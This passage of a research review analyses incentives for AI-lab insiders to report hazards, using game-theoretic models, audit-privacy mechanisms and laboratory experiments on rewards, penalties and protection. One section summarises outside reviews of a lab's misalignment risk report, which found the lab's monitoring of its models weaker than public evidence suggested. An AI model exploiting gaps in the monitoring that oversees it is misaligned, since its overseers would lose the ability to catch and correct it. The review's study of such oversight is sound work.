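Their formulas and baseline values give a less favourable result. Under the fixed scheme, the share of firms investing averages 69% over a full cycle. When both instruments adjust, it settles at 60%. The adjustable fine has the same maximum as the fixed one and can only fall below it, so firms face less deterrence. But it also removes the periods of very low investment, which might justify a lower average if those periods are especially dangerous.

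Penalties moved firms more than rewards did. In the version where both adjust, the formulas give these results:

| Change from the baseline | Share of firms investing |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Maximum fine doubled | 68% |
| Maximum reward doubled | 51% |

The difference comes from the regulator's budget. Fines bring the regulator money and rewards cost it money, so large rewards make strict supervision less attractive to it. A government that paid rewards from a separate fund could avoid much of this problem. The paper attributes the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, but the firms in its equations are not loss-averse, because they add the reward to the expected fine.

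The baseline chance that strict supervision detects neglect is 90%, which is very optimistic for a hazard that only a firm's own specialists understand. If the chance were 10%, neglect would be more profitable than investment even under constant strict supervision, unless about three-quarters of firms were already investing. Insiders could help most here, by telling inspectors where to look.

### When reports replace inspections

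Reports may also lead a regulator to do less. *How can the collaborative participation of regulators, whistleblowers, and parties effectively promote rumor management in public health emergencies?* modelled whistleblowers who get personal satisfaction from reporting. As that satisfaction increased, they reported more and the other parties disclosed facts more readily, but the regulator became less active. When reporting took more time and effort, whistleblowers reported less and the regulator had to do more.

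This substitution saves money if tips are as good as inspections. It is risky in AI regulation because insiders can miss a hazard or be afraid to report it. A regulator that had dismissed its inspectors would also find it harder to check the tips it received.

Public pressure on the regulator could limit the problem. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) modelled employees, firms and government in *The Impact of Internal Whistleblowing on Product Quality Regulation*. They found that the effect of employee reports depends on government accountability, the severity of penalties and media exposure. They compared the model with two scandals, over vaccines from Changsheng in China and drugs from Ranbaxy in India. Well-known scandals can illustrate the mechanism but cannot show how often officials ignore reports that never become public. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024) included the media as a fourth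 player in *Four-Party Evolutionary Game Analysis of Product Quality Regulation Considering Internal Employee's Participation*. In their model, insiders partly make up for what the government cannot see, and both protection and rewards influence whether they report.

Media coverage might penalize unsafe AI development where the law does not. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models journalists who investigate AI developers and tell users which products are unsafe, so that users can refuse them. The threat of lost sales, like that of a fine, could deter a lab that sells to the public, but it would have less effect on a model that the lab uses only internally.

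Firms can also try to keep their workers loyal. Tang, Wu and Sun (2021), in *Tripartite Evolution Game of Railway Safety Supervision Under the Influence of Collusion*, modelled China's railway regulator, its national railway company and front-line staff. The model includes rewards and punishments for collusion between the company and its staff, which resembles the payments for silence that Buccirossi and colleagues analysed. Using data from 2018, Tang, Wu and Sun concluded that the supervision system was in an ideal state. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a simulation, especially about collusion, since successful collusion would leave little trace in the data.

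### Paying the regulator to look

If a regulator can lose interest in inspecting, a government may want to pay it for effort. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) is an early model of such incentives for AI. It examines a proposal that AI companies must buy oversight from competing private regulators licensed by the government. A regulator can invest in good tools and staff at a cost of 1, which gives it a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, compared with no chance if it does not invest. Companies can see their regulator's effort before they decide how safe to be.

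Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay. A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

| What companies do | Bounty, invests | Bounty, does not invest | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, does not invest |
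|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Oversight makes a difference only in the third row. Under the bounty, a regulator that invests deters every company, so it catches nobody and loses money. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe. The bounty in this example is too small to cover the investment even when all companies are unsafe. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover it at first, but would fail in the same way once companies adapted. The vigilant payment makes investment worthwhile as long as the investment deters companies from being unsafe.

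Paying regulators for effective oversight is not a complete solution. If all companies become safe regardless of oversight, a regulator earns more by not investing in it, and standards can slip until unsafe behaviour returns. Where the risk is low, strong oversight can also delay useful products for little benefit. Most importantly, the government needs to learn what the regulator missed, and employees could supply this information. A tip about a hazard that an auditor overlooked would expose both the lab and the auditor, so protecting insiders could make these payments more workable.

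The objection to bounties does not apply directly to rewards for employees. A private regulator has to spend money before it can detect anything, whereas an insider often learns of a hazard through ordinary work. If a reward scheme deters all violations, employees earn nothing because they have nothing to report, but they have not wasted an investment. Advisers and law firms that specialise in tips would be more like the model's regulators.

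Stronger incentives to enforce the law can also lead to more violations. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) shows this in a version of the inspection game in which the inspector commits to a strategy first. One plausible reason is that an inspector who profits from each catch would rather inspect slightly too little to deter violations.

Concern for its reputation might keep a regulator enforcing rules even when every developer is safe. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio et al., 2025) models users, AI developers and regulators, with a reward for regulators that catch unsafe developers. If users adopt AI regardless of how it is regulated, enforcing rules against a safe developer only costs the regulator money. If users adopt AI only when the regulator is known to be strict, the regulator gains 4 from adoption. That gain exceeds the cost of enforcement in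 the low-cost case (0.5) but not in the high-cost case (5), so the regulator has a reason to stay strict with safe developers only when enforcement costs are low.

Buscemi and colleagues also had language models play the three roles. Making users' trust conditional on the regulator's reputation encouraged safe development and strict regulation when GPT-4o played the roles, but led to low trust when Mistral Large did. The payoffs were the same, so the difference came from the models, which makes these experiments weak evidence about what officials or companies would do.

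### What simulations with chosen numbers can show

A simulation can disprove a general claim. The claim that larger rewards always improve safety needs conditions if there is even one coherent model in which they weaken supervision. Simulations can also show which quantities are worth measuring. The recalculation of the 2018 model suggests measuring how much danger insiders personally face and whether a reward depends on the regulator's own activity.

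Evolutionary game models cannot show how large an effect would be in practice when the modellers chose the payoffs. Running a model from many starting points does not solve this. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) ran its model of AI firms, users and regulators from 64 combinations of initial behaviour. With weak incentives, all 64 ended in non-cooperation, so the starting point did not matter under the chosen payoffs. Other payoffs could have produced a different outcome.

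Comparisons with real data also need care. In the 2019 model of small enterprises, reporting to the government alone had a low effect on safety, smaller than that of exposing hazards to the public. To validate the model, the researchers asked employees to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each action helps. Reporting to the government scored 3.63 and public exposure 2.48, the opposite order. The paper nevertheless labelled the first score "low" and the second "medium", and concluded that the survey and the model agreed. Even if the order had matched, the survey would have shown only what employees believe about each action's effect.

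The assumption that players imitate each other is also doubtful for AI. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 AI companies and 50 regulators, while only a handful of labs train the most capable models. They acknowledge that large companies may plan ahead more than small ones and copy their peers less. A lab that expected inspections to fall after a quiet year could wait until then to break the rules.

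Imitation is more realistic for employees in one respect: few people report their employer more than once, so they cannot learn by trial and error, but they can watch what happens to colleagues who report. It is less realistic in another, because the replicator equation assumes that employees see average results. They mostly hear about the cases that became public, and they don't learn from settlements that firms keep confidential.

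## Models of reports that a regulator cannot verify

Most of the models above assume that a court or an agency can eventually find out whether a tip is true, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Many warnings from insiders at AI labs would be unverifiable, meaning that the recipient cannot tell from the available evidence whether they are true. For example, an evaluator might tell a regulator that the safeguards on an unreleased model are too easy to bypass. The regulator would have no copy of the model to test, and the lab's own specialists may disagree about what level of risk is acceptable.

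The regulator could investigate, but doing so could expose the person who made the report, even if the regulator never reveals a name. If only four people ran the test behind the warning and investigators arrive a week later, the lab has only four suspects.

### Why a regulator should sometimes act without a report

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game between a regulator, a firm that may misbehave and an employee who sees what the firm does. The firm cannot read the employee's message to the regulator, but it can see whether the regulator intervenes. The firm threatens to punish the employee if the regulator does.

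If the regulator intervenes after every report and never otherwise, the firm can silence employees by threatening to retaliate against anyone who reports. Employees who believe the threat stay silent, so the regulator doesn't intervene and the firm never has to carry out the threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that a regulator that responds too closely to reports stops receiving them. It has to weaken the link between reports and interventions by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not acting on one.

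In a simplified version of the game with invented numbers, the regulator investigates 60% of reports. An investigation costs the firm $10 million, and punishing the employee costs it another $5 million in legal bills and lost staff. If the firm makes no threat, the employee reports, and the firm expects to lose $6 million. A threat keeps the employee silent, but the firm then has to punish them after any investigation, because it can't tell whether they reported.

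| Chance of investigation without a report | Firm's expected cost with a threat | Firm's expected cost without a threat | Does the threat pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $6 million | Yes |
| 20% | $3 million | $6 million | Yes |
| 40% | $6 million | $6 million | Break-even |
| 50% | $7.5 million | $6 million | No |

The regulator needs fewer random investigations if it ignores more reports. If it investigates after only 30% of reports, the break-even point falls from 40% to 20%. Stronger legal protection that raised the firm's cost of retaliating from $5 million to $20 million would also lower the break-even point to 20%.

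In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's game, a regulator that receives plenty of tips would be mistaken to stop investigating firms at random, because each remaining investigation would then be a clearer sign that somebody had reported. Random investigations are expensive and burden firms that have done nothing wrong, which may tempt a regulator with plenty of tips to drop them, as the regulators in some of the evolutionary models did when workers reported more.

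### Why few complaints can be a bad sign

Suppose five people at one lab know of a hazard, and four of them report it. At a second lab, 40 people know of hazards, but only two report them because managers have threatened the staff. A regulator that inspected the lab with more complaints would choose the first, and the second would avoid inspection because of its threats.

Judging a policy by the number of complaints is just as hard. If complaints rise after a government strengthens protection, there may be more hazards, or people may be less afraid to report them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel showed that a regulator can still use unverifiable reports to evaluate a policy if it accounts for how the policy changes what people are willing to say.

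A field experiment at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer gives an idea of how many people may be staying silent. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues asked 2,245 workers about harassment by their direct supervisor, according to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, a site about development economics. Some workers answered in the usual way. For others, the survey recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a supervisor who saw a complaint could not tell whether the worker had made it. The researchers call this "hard garbling".

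| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

Researchers can correct for the random complaints afterwards. If the survey records a share g of non-complaints as complaints, and complaints then make up a share y of all responses, the share of people who really complained is (y − g)/(1 − g). If g is 20% and y is 25%, about 6% of people really complained.

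The researchers also tried building rapport with workers and removing the information that identified their team, but neither increased reporting. Workers seem to have wanted a way to deny their complaint more than general reassurance. However, the survey could not confirm that the additional complaints were true.

This method suits a yes-or-no question put to thousands of people. In a ten-person evaluation team, a garbling rate of 20% would produce about two false complaints on average, which could easily hide a single true complaint. A survey also can't generate a convincing technical report at random, so it can reveal that a team is worried but not what the hazard is.

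### Limiting what audits reveal

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, asked how much a firm can learn from a series of audits. At each step in their model, an auditor collects new reports about a fixed set of targets and chooses one to audit. A target can be a lab, or a team or safety process within a lab. After an audit, the auditor resets that target's report count to zero.

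The auditor keeps the reports secret, but the labs see every audit. Richter and Kusner assume that a lab trying to work out whether a particular report exists already knows the auditor's procedure and every other report.

They protect that report with a form of differential privacy, a standard way to limit what an output reveals about any one piece of input. For every set A of possible audit histories, the auditor's procedure must satisfy:

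Pr(history in A, with the report) ≤ Pr(history in A, without the report) + δ

Under the (0, δ) guarantee, a report can raise or lower the probability of an audit by at most δ. The zero means that the guarantee allows no additional change by a multiplicative factor. If δ is 0.1 and a lab has a 20% chance of an audit without the report, the report can raise that chance to 30% at most.

The guarantee also limits how much watching the audits helps the lab guess whether the report exists. If π is the lab's initial probability that the report exists, its chance of guessing correctly rises by at most δ times the smaller of π and 1 − π. This limit is highest, at δ/2, when π is 50%. With δ at 0.1, a lab that started at 50% would guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

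The limit applies to each report separately. An employee who files three reports could give the lab an advantage of up to 15 percentage points instead of 5. To cap the advantage at 5 points, the auditor would have to set δ at about 0.033.

The limit on guessing is also an average over all outcomes, so an employee could still come under heavy suspicion after a particular audit. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain employee reported. If a report raises the chance of an audit from 20% to 30%, an audit raises the lab's suspicion to 14%. But if the auditor chooses among 50 teams, each team has only a 2% chance of a random audit, and under the guarantee, a report can raise that to 12%. An audit would then raise the suspicion to 40%. A manager might retaliate without proof, so narrower audit targets can endanger reporters even when δ stays the same.

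### Simple randomisation and the noisy count

The obvious way to achieve the guarantee is to randomise the choice of target. With probability p, the auditor picks a target at random, and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner proved that with C targets, p must be at least:

1 − δ·C/(C − 1)

For five labs and δ = 0.1, the auditor must ignore the reports at least 1 − 0.1 × 5/4, or 87.5%, of the time. This share is so high because the first report has a large effect. With no reports, each lab has a 20% chance of an audit. A single report puts one lab in the lead, and whenever the auditor follows the reports, that lab's chance rises by 80 points, to 100%. To keep the average rise to 10 points, the auditor can follow the reports at most 12.5% of the time.

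The auditor therefore misses the most-reported lab at least 70% of the time (0.875 × 4/5), while a completely random choice would miss it 80% of the time. This holds whether that lab has one more report than the others or a hundred more.

Richter and Kusner's alternative adds the randomness to the counts instead. The auditor keeps a running count of reports for each lab, adds random noise to every count, and audits the lab with the highest noisy count. One report makes little difference next to the noise, but a large number of reports stands out. The scale of the noise is:

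σ = M / (2·Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and M grows slowly with the number of audit decisions the auditor plans to make. For a single decision M is 1, so with δ = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about four reports. If one of five labs leads and the other four are level, the formulas give these results:

| Lead of the most-reported lab | Simple randomisation misses it | Noisy count misses it |
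|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 70% | 74% |
| 2 reports | 70% | 66% |
| 4 reports | 70% | 50% |
| 8 reports | 70% | 21% |
| 16 reports | 70% | 1% |

The noisy count is far better when there are many reports, but slightly worse when one lab leads by a single report. If the auditor plans 100 decisions, the noise in each count typically rises to six to eight reports, so a lab needs up to twice the lead to stand out as clearly as in a shorter programme.

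In Richter and Kusner's simulation of continuing audits, choices based on the noisy count stayed close to those of an auditor that always follows the reports. The simulation had 50 targets and about 11 new reports for every audit decision. AI labs are unlikely to generate that many reports, as AIWI has documented 22 insiders at AI labs in total. A regulator could halve the noise by doubling δ to 0.2, but that would also double a lab's possible advantage in guessing, to 10 points.

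The mechanism also counts every report equally, which is a poor way to set priorities when hazards differ so much in severity. One engineer's warning about stolen model weights should come before a dozen complaints about late paperwork.

With only five labs, a regulator could audit every lab on a fixed schedule, so the timing would not expose anyone who had reported. Reports would then help inspectors decide what to examine. Their questions could still expose the reporter, since asking for the results of one test from one night would give the lab a strong clue about who had reported. Richter and Kusner warn that their guarantee does not cover audits with too narrow a scope. Inspectors could hide the relevant question in a long list that they put to every lab.

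### Reports that wait for other reports

Some employees would report only if others did too. In 2012, Ayres and Unkovic proposed information escrows for such cases. An employee deposits an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only after receiving enough corroboration, such as a second allegation about the same conduct.

Suppose three evaluators know of a hazard, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it alone. The regulator then has a 27% chance of hearing about it. If each has a 50% chance of using an escrow that requires two allegations, the regulator's chance of hearing rises to 50%. But there is also a 38% chance that exactly one evaluator uses the escrow, in which case the warning stays in escrow. That may be acceptable for misconduct that has already happened, but it could be disastrous for a model that the lab plans to release next week.

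Cashman (2026) analysed a public version of this idea in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*. People sign a statement, and an administrator publishes all the names once enough people have signed. If too few sign, nobody learns who did. Cashman compared this arrangement with speaking openly, where everyone who speaks is exposed even if few others join.

His model relies on several conditions:

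- Retaliation against each person must become weaker as the group grows. If a firm can dismiss 50 people as easily as five, the contract only adds the effort of signing.
- A committed core of people must be willing to take part whatever others do. When conditions are favourable, this core must be large enough to reach the threshold by itself.
- The threshold must be within reach, and high enough that the people who join feel safe when the names come out.
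- The administrator must keep the names secret if the contract fails.

In Cashman's numerical example, a number between 0 and 1 describes how favourable conditions are for speaking out. The undecided sign the contract when this number is above 0.618, but they speak openly without the contract only when it is above 0.643. The contract therefore changes what people do only between these two values, though its effect there can be large. At 0.63, only the committed core, 48% of the relevant population, would speak openly without the contract. If it were offered, 70% would sign, exceeding the 60% threshold for publication.

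Under Cashman's formulas, this small advantage disappears if there is even a 1.6% chance that the administrator is secretly collecting names for the employer. He suggests that a regulator, an independent lawyer or a group of trustees could hold the names, or that encryption could prevent any one of them from reading a list that falls short of the threshold. Some signers may also be plants who intend to disown the statement once it appears. If signers are safe with 20 remaining supporters and up to five might withdraw, the threshold has to be 25.

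Former employees who have already spoken publicly could form the committed core at an AI lab. The contract would suit a concern that hundreds of staff share, such as pressure to shorten safety testing. It would be of little use for a hazard known only to a team of six, because a list of four names from that team would barely protect the people on it.

Rewards can work against this kind of cooperation. Cashman notes that if only the first person to report gets paid, people can be less willing to report when others are willing to. Splitting the reward among everyone whose report was in escrow would reduce this conflict, but each person would get less.

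Accusations from several reporters can be weak evidence even when they agree. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models offenders who can commit several offences and witnesses who fear retaliation. In this model, accusations can become almost uninformative if an authority pools them to decide whether the accused committed at least one offence, and the punishment is severe. The offender's behaviour gives a witness to one offence reason to think others saw nothing, and a witness who expects no support is more afraid to speak.

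Several reports about the same event avoid this problem, because each witness knows that the others saw it too. But five evaluators who all relied on one faulty test result would agree and still be wrong.

### Making a report easier to check

A regulator can also try to verify more reports, most directly by hiring technical staff. Suppose one in five warnings is sound. If a reviewer judges 60% of warnings correctly, only 27% of the warnings they accept will be sound. If the reviewer judges 90% correctly, the figure rises to 69%. With a second reviewer who is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes, 95% of the warnings that both accept will be sound.

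Better reviewers also make rewards and penalties work better, since false reports limit how large a useful reward can be. Good reviewers are hard to recruit because the labs want to hire the same people. Reviewers who all come from one lab may share its blind spots, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

Documents help by turning a broad judgement into a narrow question of fact. A regulator needs experts, and probably the model itself, to assess a claim that a model is dangerous, but it mostly needs the lab's log to assess a claim that the lab announced a passed test when the log recorded a failure. An insider who can describe a hazard as a claim the regulator can check against documents has a much better chance of being believed.

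The most useful documents can also be the most dangerous for an insider to hand over. If three people opened a file and one copied it, the lab's access records may identify the source, and no randomised audit can prevent that. The insider could instead tell the regulator the file's name and where the lab keeps it. The regulator could then request the same category of records from every lab, which would hide the tip and give the regulator the original file. This works only if the regulator has the legal power to demand the records and the lab has not deleted them.

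Insiders may be unsure whether a worry is justified. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, they can ask independent experts questions without disclosing confidential information. The answers can help an insider drop the matter before risking a career over a result that is common and harmless, or write a clearer report if it is serious. Because the experts cannot see the evidence, however, they can say what a type of result usually means but not whether the insider's result is real.

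### What outside experts learn from access

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much a judgement can depend on non-public material. METR published the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

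A regulator that had read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring. If an employee had warned it that the monitoring was weak, the warning would have contradicted the report and might have looked like a personal grievance. The internal examples would have made the same warning plausible. Even these reviewers saw only what Anthropic had written down. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of their review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

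METR had wider access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

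Outside readers must take much of such reviews on trust. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In METR's related study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers at least know from METR's statement about the redactions that the public evidence is incomplete, which they might not learn from a lab's own report.

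In October 2026, shortly before METR published the first of these reviews, Anthropic agreed to closer scrutiny. As UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that month, the researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications but can still ask for removals in narrow categories such as customer data. It also encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

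That encouragement could give employees some of the deniability that Richter and Kusner tried to create with random noise. If dozens of employees talk to METR every week, a critical finding does not point to any one of them. The protection would weaken if only worried employees used the channel, or if a finding relied on information that only three people had.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expected the six researchers to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents. Employees could help by telling them which documents to read first. But METR is not a public authority, so talking to its researchers does not count as a tip, and METR cannot fine a lab or order it to delay a release.

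## Experiments on rewards, duties and protection

In the models so far, the modeller decided how strongly people respond to money, penalties and conscience. Experiments measure those responses by putting people in the same situation under different rules and counting how many report.

### Four kinds of law in one survey

In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) compared the main options by giving a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees a story in which a worker discovers fraud by their employer. Only the law varied between groups: it could protect people who reported, impose a duty to report, fine people who stayed silent, or offer a low or high reward. Participants then predicted what they and other people would do.

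The more severe people judged the fraud to be, the more willing they were to report it. People with a strong inner motive to report gave similar answers under every law, while those with a weak one were most willing to report when the law offered a high reward or fined people for staying silent. In some cases, offering money led to less reporting.

In the inequality from the first section, a person with a high M reports even without a reward, so offering one changes little. An engineer who believes that a release could kill people may need no reward to report it, but the same engineer might see a misstated test result as a technicality and need a good reason to risk a career over it.

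Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, considered the differences between the laws in this survey too small to settle policy. Participants were also predicting their own behavior, and they expected to report more often than other people would, so some probably overestimated how often they would report. About 60% of empirical studies of internal whistleblowing rely on such stated intentions, according to IZA World of Labor, and only about 20% are experiments in which choices have real consequences.

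### Rewards, penalties and plain commands

Schmolke and Utikal ran one of those experiments, with 505 participants at a German university. Each group of five players started with 100 points apiece, worth €5. One player could switch to a division that raised their own payoff and a second player's to 120 points, cut a third player's to 60 and left the other two at 100. Three players then learned of the switch: the second, the third and one of the two whose payoff stayed the same. The computer picked one of these three, who could pay 6 points to inform the fifth player. The fifth player could then take points from the player who had made the switch.

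Some groups played without incentives. Others had a reward of 10 or 50 points for reporting, or a penalty of 10 or 50 points for silence. In another version, players simply read in the instructions that they were obliged to report.

| Incentive | Reported after gaining | Reported when unaffected | Reported after losing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| Command only | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
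| Low reward | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| High reward | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Low penalty | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| High penalty | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

Even an unenforced command to report raised reporting by 22 percentage points. Players chose anonymously, so they had no reputation to protect. A duty to report might therefore influence some lab staff even if the government rarely enforced it, although obeying cost these players only €0.30.

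Lab employees with equity most resemble the players who gained from the misconduct. Only 44% of them reported when offered the low reward, while 87% reported when facing the low penalty. Each figure comes from about 15 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Players in the game kept their 20-point gain after reporting, whereas an employee's shares could lose value if a report led to a large fine or a delayed release.

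Overall, about 93% of players reported under penalties and 83% under rewards, even though the money at stake was the same. With the low reward, a player who reported ended up 4 points better off than one who stayed silent (10 − 6). With the low penalty, a player lost 6 points by reporting and 10 by staying silent, so the difference was again 4. Schmolke and Utikal suggest that people may dislike losing points more than they like winning them, or that they may have reported to avoid the risk of a penalty.

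But this game always penalized players who had chosen silence if the computer picked them. A real authority has to discover both the hazard and the person who knew about it. If the authority discovers silence with probability d, a player who cares only about money gives up 6 points to avoid the high penalty of 50 points when 50d is more than 6, so d has to exceed 12%. For the low penalty of 10 points, d has to exceed 60%. Authorities want insiders' help mainly where they discover little by themselves, so Schmolke and Utikal thought rewards would usually work better in practice, despite their own results.

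The high reward may have encouraged misconduct. The first player chose misconduct in 6 of 18 groups with the high reward and in 1 of 17 groups without incentives, but the difference is only weakly significant. The reward also came from the experimenters, so misconduct brought new money into the group. A reward paid out of the wrongdoer's fine would not add money.

### Who receives the report

In a second experiment, with 364 participants, Schmolke and Utikal varied how the misconduct affected the person who received the report. Of the players who had lost points, 76% reported to a recipient who had also lost points, but only 41% reported to one who had gained. They were right to expect little from recipients who had gained, who took an average of 8 points from the wrongdoer, compared with 73 for those who had lost. An employee may likewise expect little from reporting to a manager whose bonus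 depends on releasing a model on time.

A firm can make things worse by setting up a reporting channel and then doing little with the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant. Almost nobody reported misconduct, and it was more common than in groups with no reporting system. The paper suggests that the system weakened people's own motivation to follow the rules.

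### Money and public approval

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, simulated a workplace in the laboratory with 471 participants in California. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved problems together for shared earnings so that they would feel some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's fund by breaking the law, which cost each of six "members of the public" $1. Employees shared in the fund. Before learning what the manager had done, they decided whether they would report a violation. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and in half the versions it earned the employee a $5 reward.

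Butler and colleagues also varied whether the public knew that the violation cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face.

| Public knew of the harm | Public could judge | Reported without a reward | Reported with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

In three of the four settings, the reward raised reporting by between 31 and 40 points. It also worked well alongside public judgement. Butler and colleagues found no sign that payment reduced the value of public approval, though they had expected it might by making a whistleblower look greedy. When the public knew of the harm, the chance of approval increased reporting only among employees who were also paid.

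When the public did not know of the harm, employees seem to have expected disapproval, and the prospect of being judged reduced reporting by about 15 points on average. The public also cannot see a hazard in an unreleased model, so an insider who reports one may look disloyal to people who do not know what the report prevented. This is an argument for keeping the insider's name confidential.

The exception in the third row is hard to explain. Butler and colleagues suggest that the money may have crowded out employees' moral motive to report, which may have been stronger when the public knew of the harm. But an employee with no moral motive left would still have made $2.50 by reporting, and 79% of employees in that setting turned the money down. Something must have weighed against reporting, such as loyalty to the firm or discomfort at being paid. Butler and colleagues also suggest that employees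 may have turned down the reward to prove to themselves that they were loyal. The exception could also be due to chance, since the row compares 22 unpaid employees with 24 paid ones.

The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence. Only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law. Managers broke it less often when employees could earn a reward, but the difference was not statistically significant.

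### Small rewards and conscience

Schmolke and Utikal found that a low reward more than doubled reporting. This is evidence against the idea that money crowds out conscience. If it did, small rewards should be the most likely to reduce reporting, because they could weaken the moral motive without adding much in its place. Schmolke and Utikal also cite a 2013 tax-evasion experiment by Breuer, in which reporting rose with the size of the reward.

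Feldman and Lobel's survey and a vignette experiment with auditors and accountants point the other way. In the experiment, described in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (2017), participants read about a fraud by a superior and judged how likely a potential whistleblower was to report it. The paper concluded that financial incentives can discourage reporting in certain contexts. The researchers were interested in the minimum amounts that reward programmes set. According to Florida Atlantic University's account of the work, the SEC pays only if the tip leads to a recovery of at least $1 million, and the threshold at the US tax authority can be $2 million. A person who knows of a smaller fraud sees that the programme would pay other people, but not them, for reporting.

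The size of the reward relative to the cost of reporting could explain much of this disagreement. The "low" reward in Schmolke and Utikal's game was 10 points against a cost of 6, so even a player who cared only about points would have reported. In a story about fraud at work, participants can imagine losing a job, which a small reward would not cover. Laboratory experiments have therefore mostly tested small rewards that still exceeded the cost of reporting. Schmolke and Utikal accept that a lower reward might have crowded out moral motives for reporting.

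Players in the games may also have felt little moral pressure to report, so incentives had little to displace. Without an incentive, only 18% of unaffected players reported a stranger's unfair division of points. A story about fraud probably arouses stronger feelings, and survey participants may not like to admit that money would influence them.

A government that paid AI insiders only for tips leading to large fines could run into the threshold problem. Someone who knew of a serious hazard that broke no law might conclude that the authority did not value such reports. One alternative is a "prosocial" reward, which benefits other people. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that prosocial rewards made people more likely to report and were no less motivating than cash. They found weak evidence that these rewards worked by making the report seem more moral, and no such effect for cash.

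External rewards might also discourage internal reporting. Iwasaki's model, described earlier, predicts that a large enough reward would end it. But in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* (2025), Iwasaki calls it unjustified to claim that rewards considerably reduce internal reporting, partly because concern for others is a crucial motive for reporting both internally and externally.

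### Protection and false reports

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested what happens when a report protects an employee from dismissal. Their 600 participants each played 30 rounds in groups of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party. The employer could gain 50 points through misconduct that harmed the third party, but paid a fine of 60 if the prosecutor uncovered it. The employee could report, truthfully or not, and the prosecutor decided whether to investigate. The employer could then dismiss an unprotected employee.

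Half of the employees were less productive than the replacement the employer could hire, so they expected to lose their jobs whatever they did. The other half were more productive. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for groups with a less productive employee and the second for groups with a more productive one.

| When the employee gets protection | Reported real misconduct | Reported invented misconduct | Prosecutors investigated a report | Employers misbehaved |
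|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% | 38% / 42% |
| After any report | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% | 39% / 56% |
| If the report leads to an investigation | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 79% | 31% / 56% |
| Only if the investigation confirms it | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% | 20% / 46% |

When employees had no protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported, but only 1% of those who stayed silent. Many employers retaliated even though they lost money by replacing a productive employee with a less productive one.

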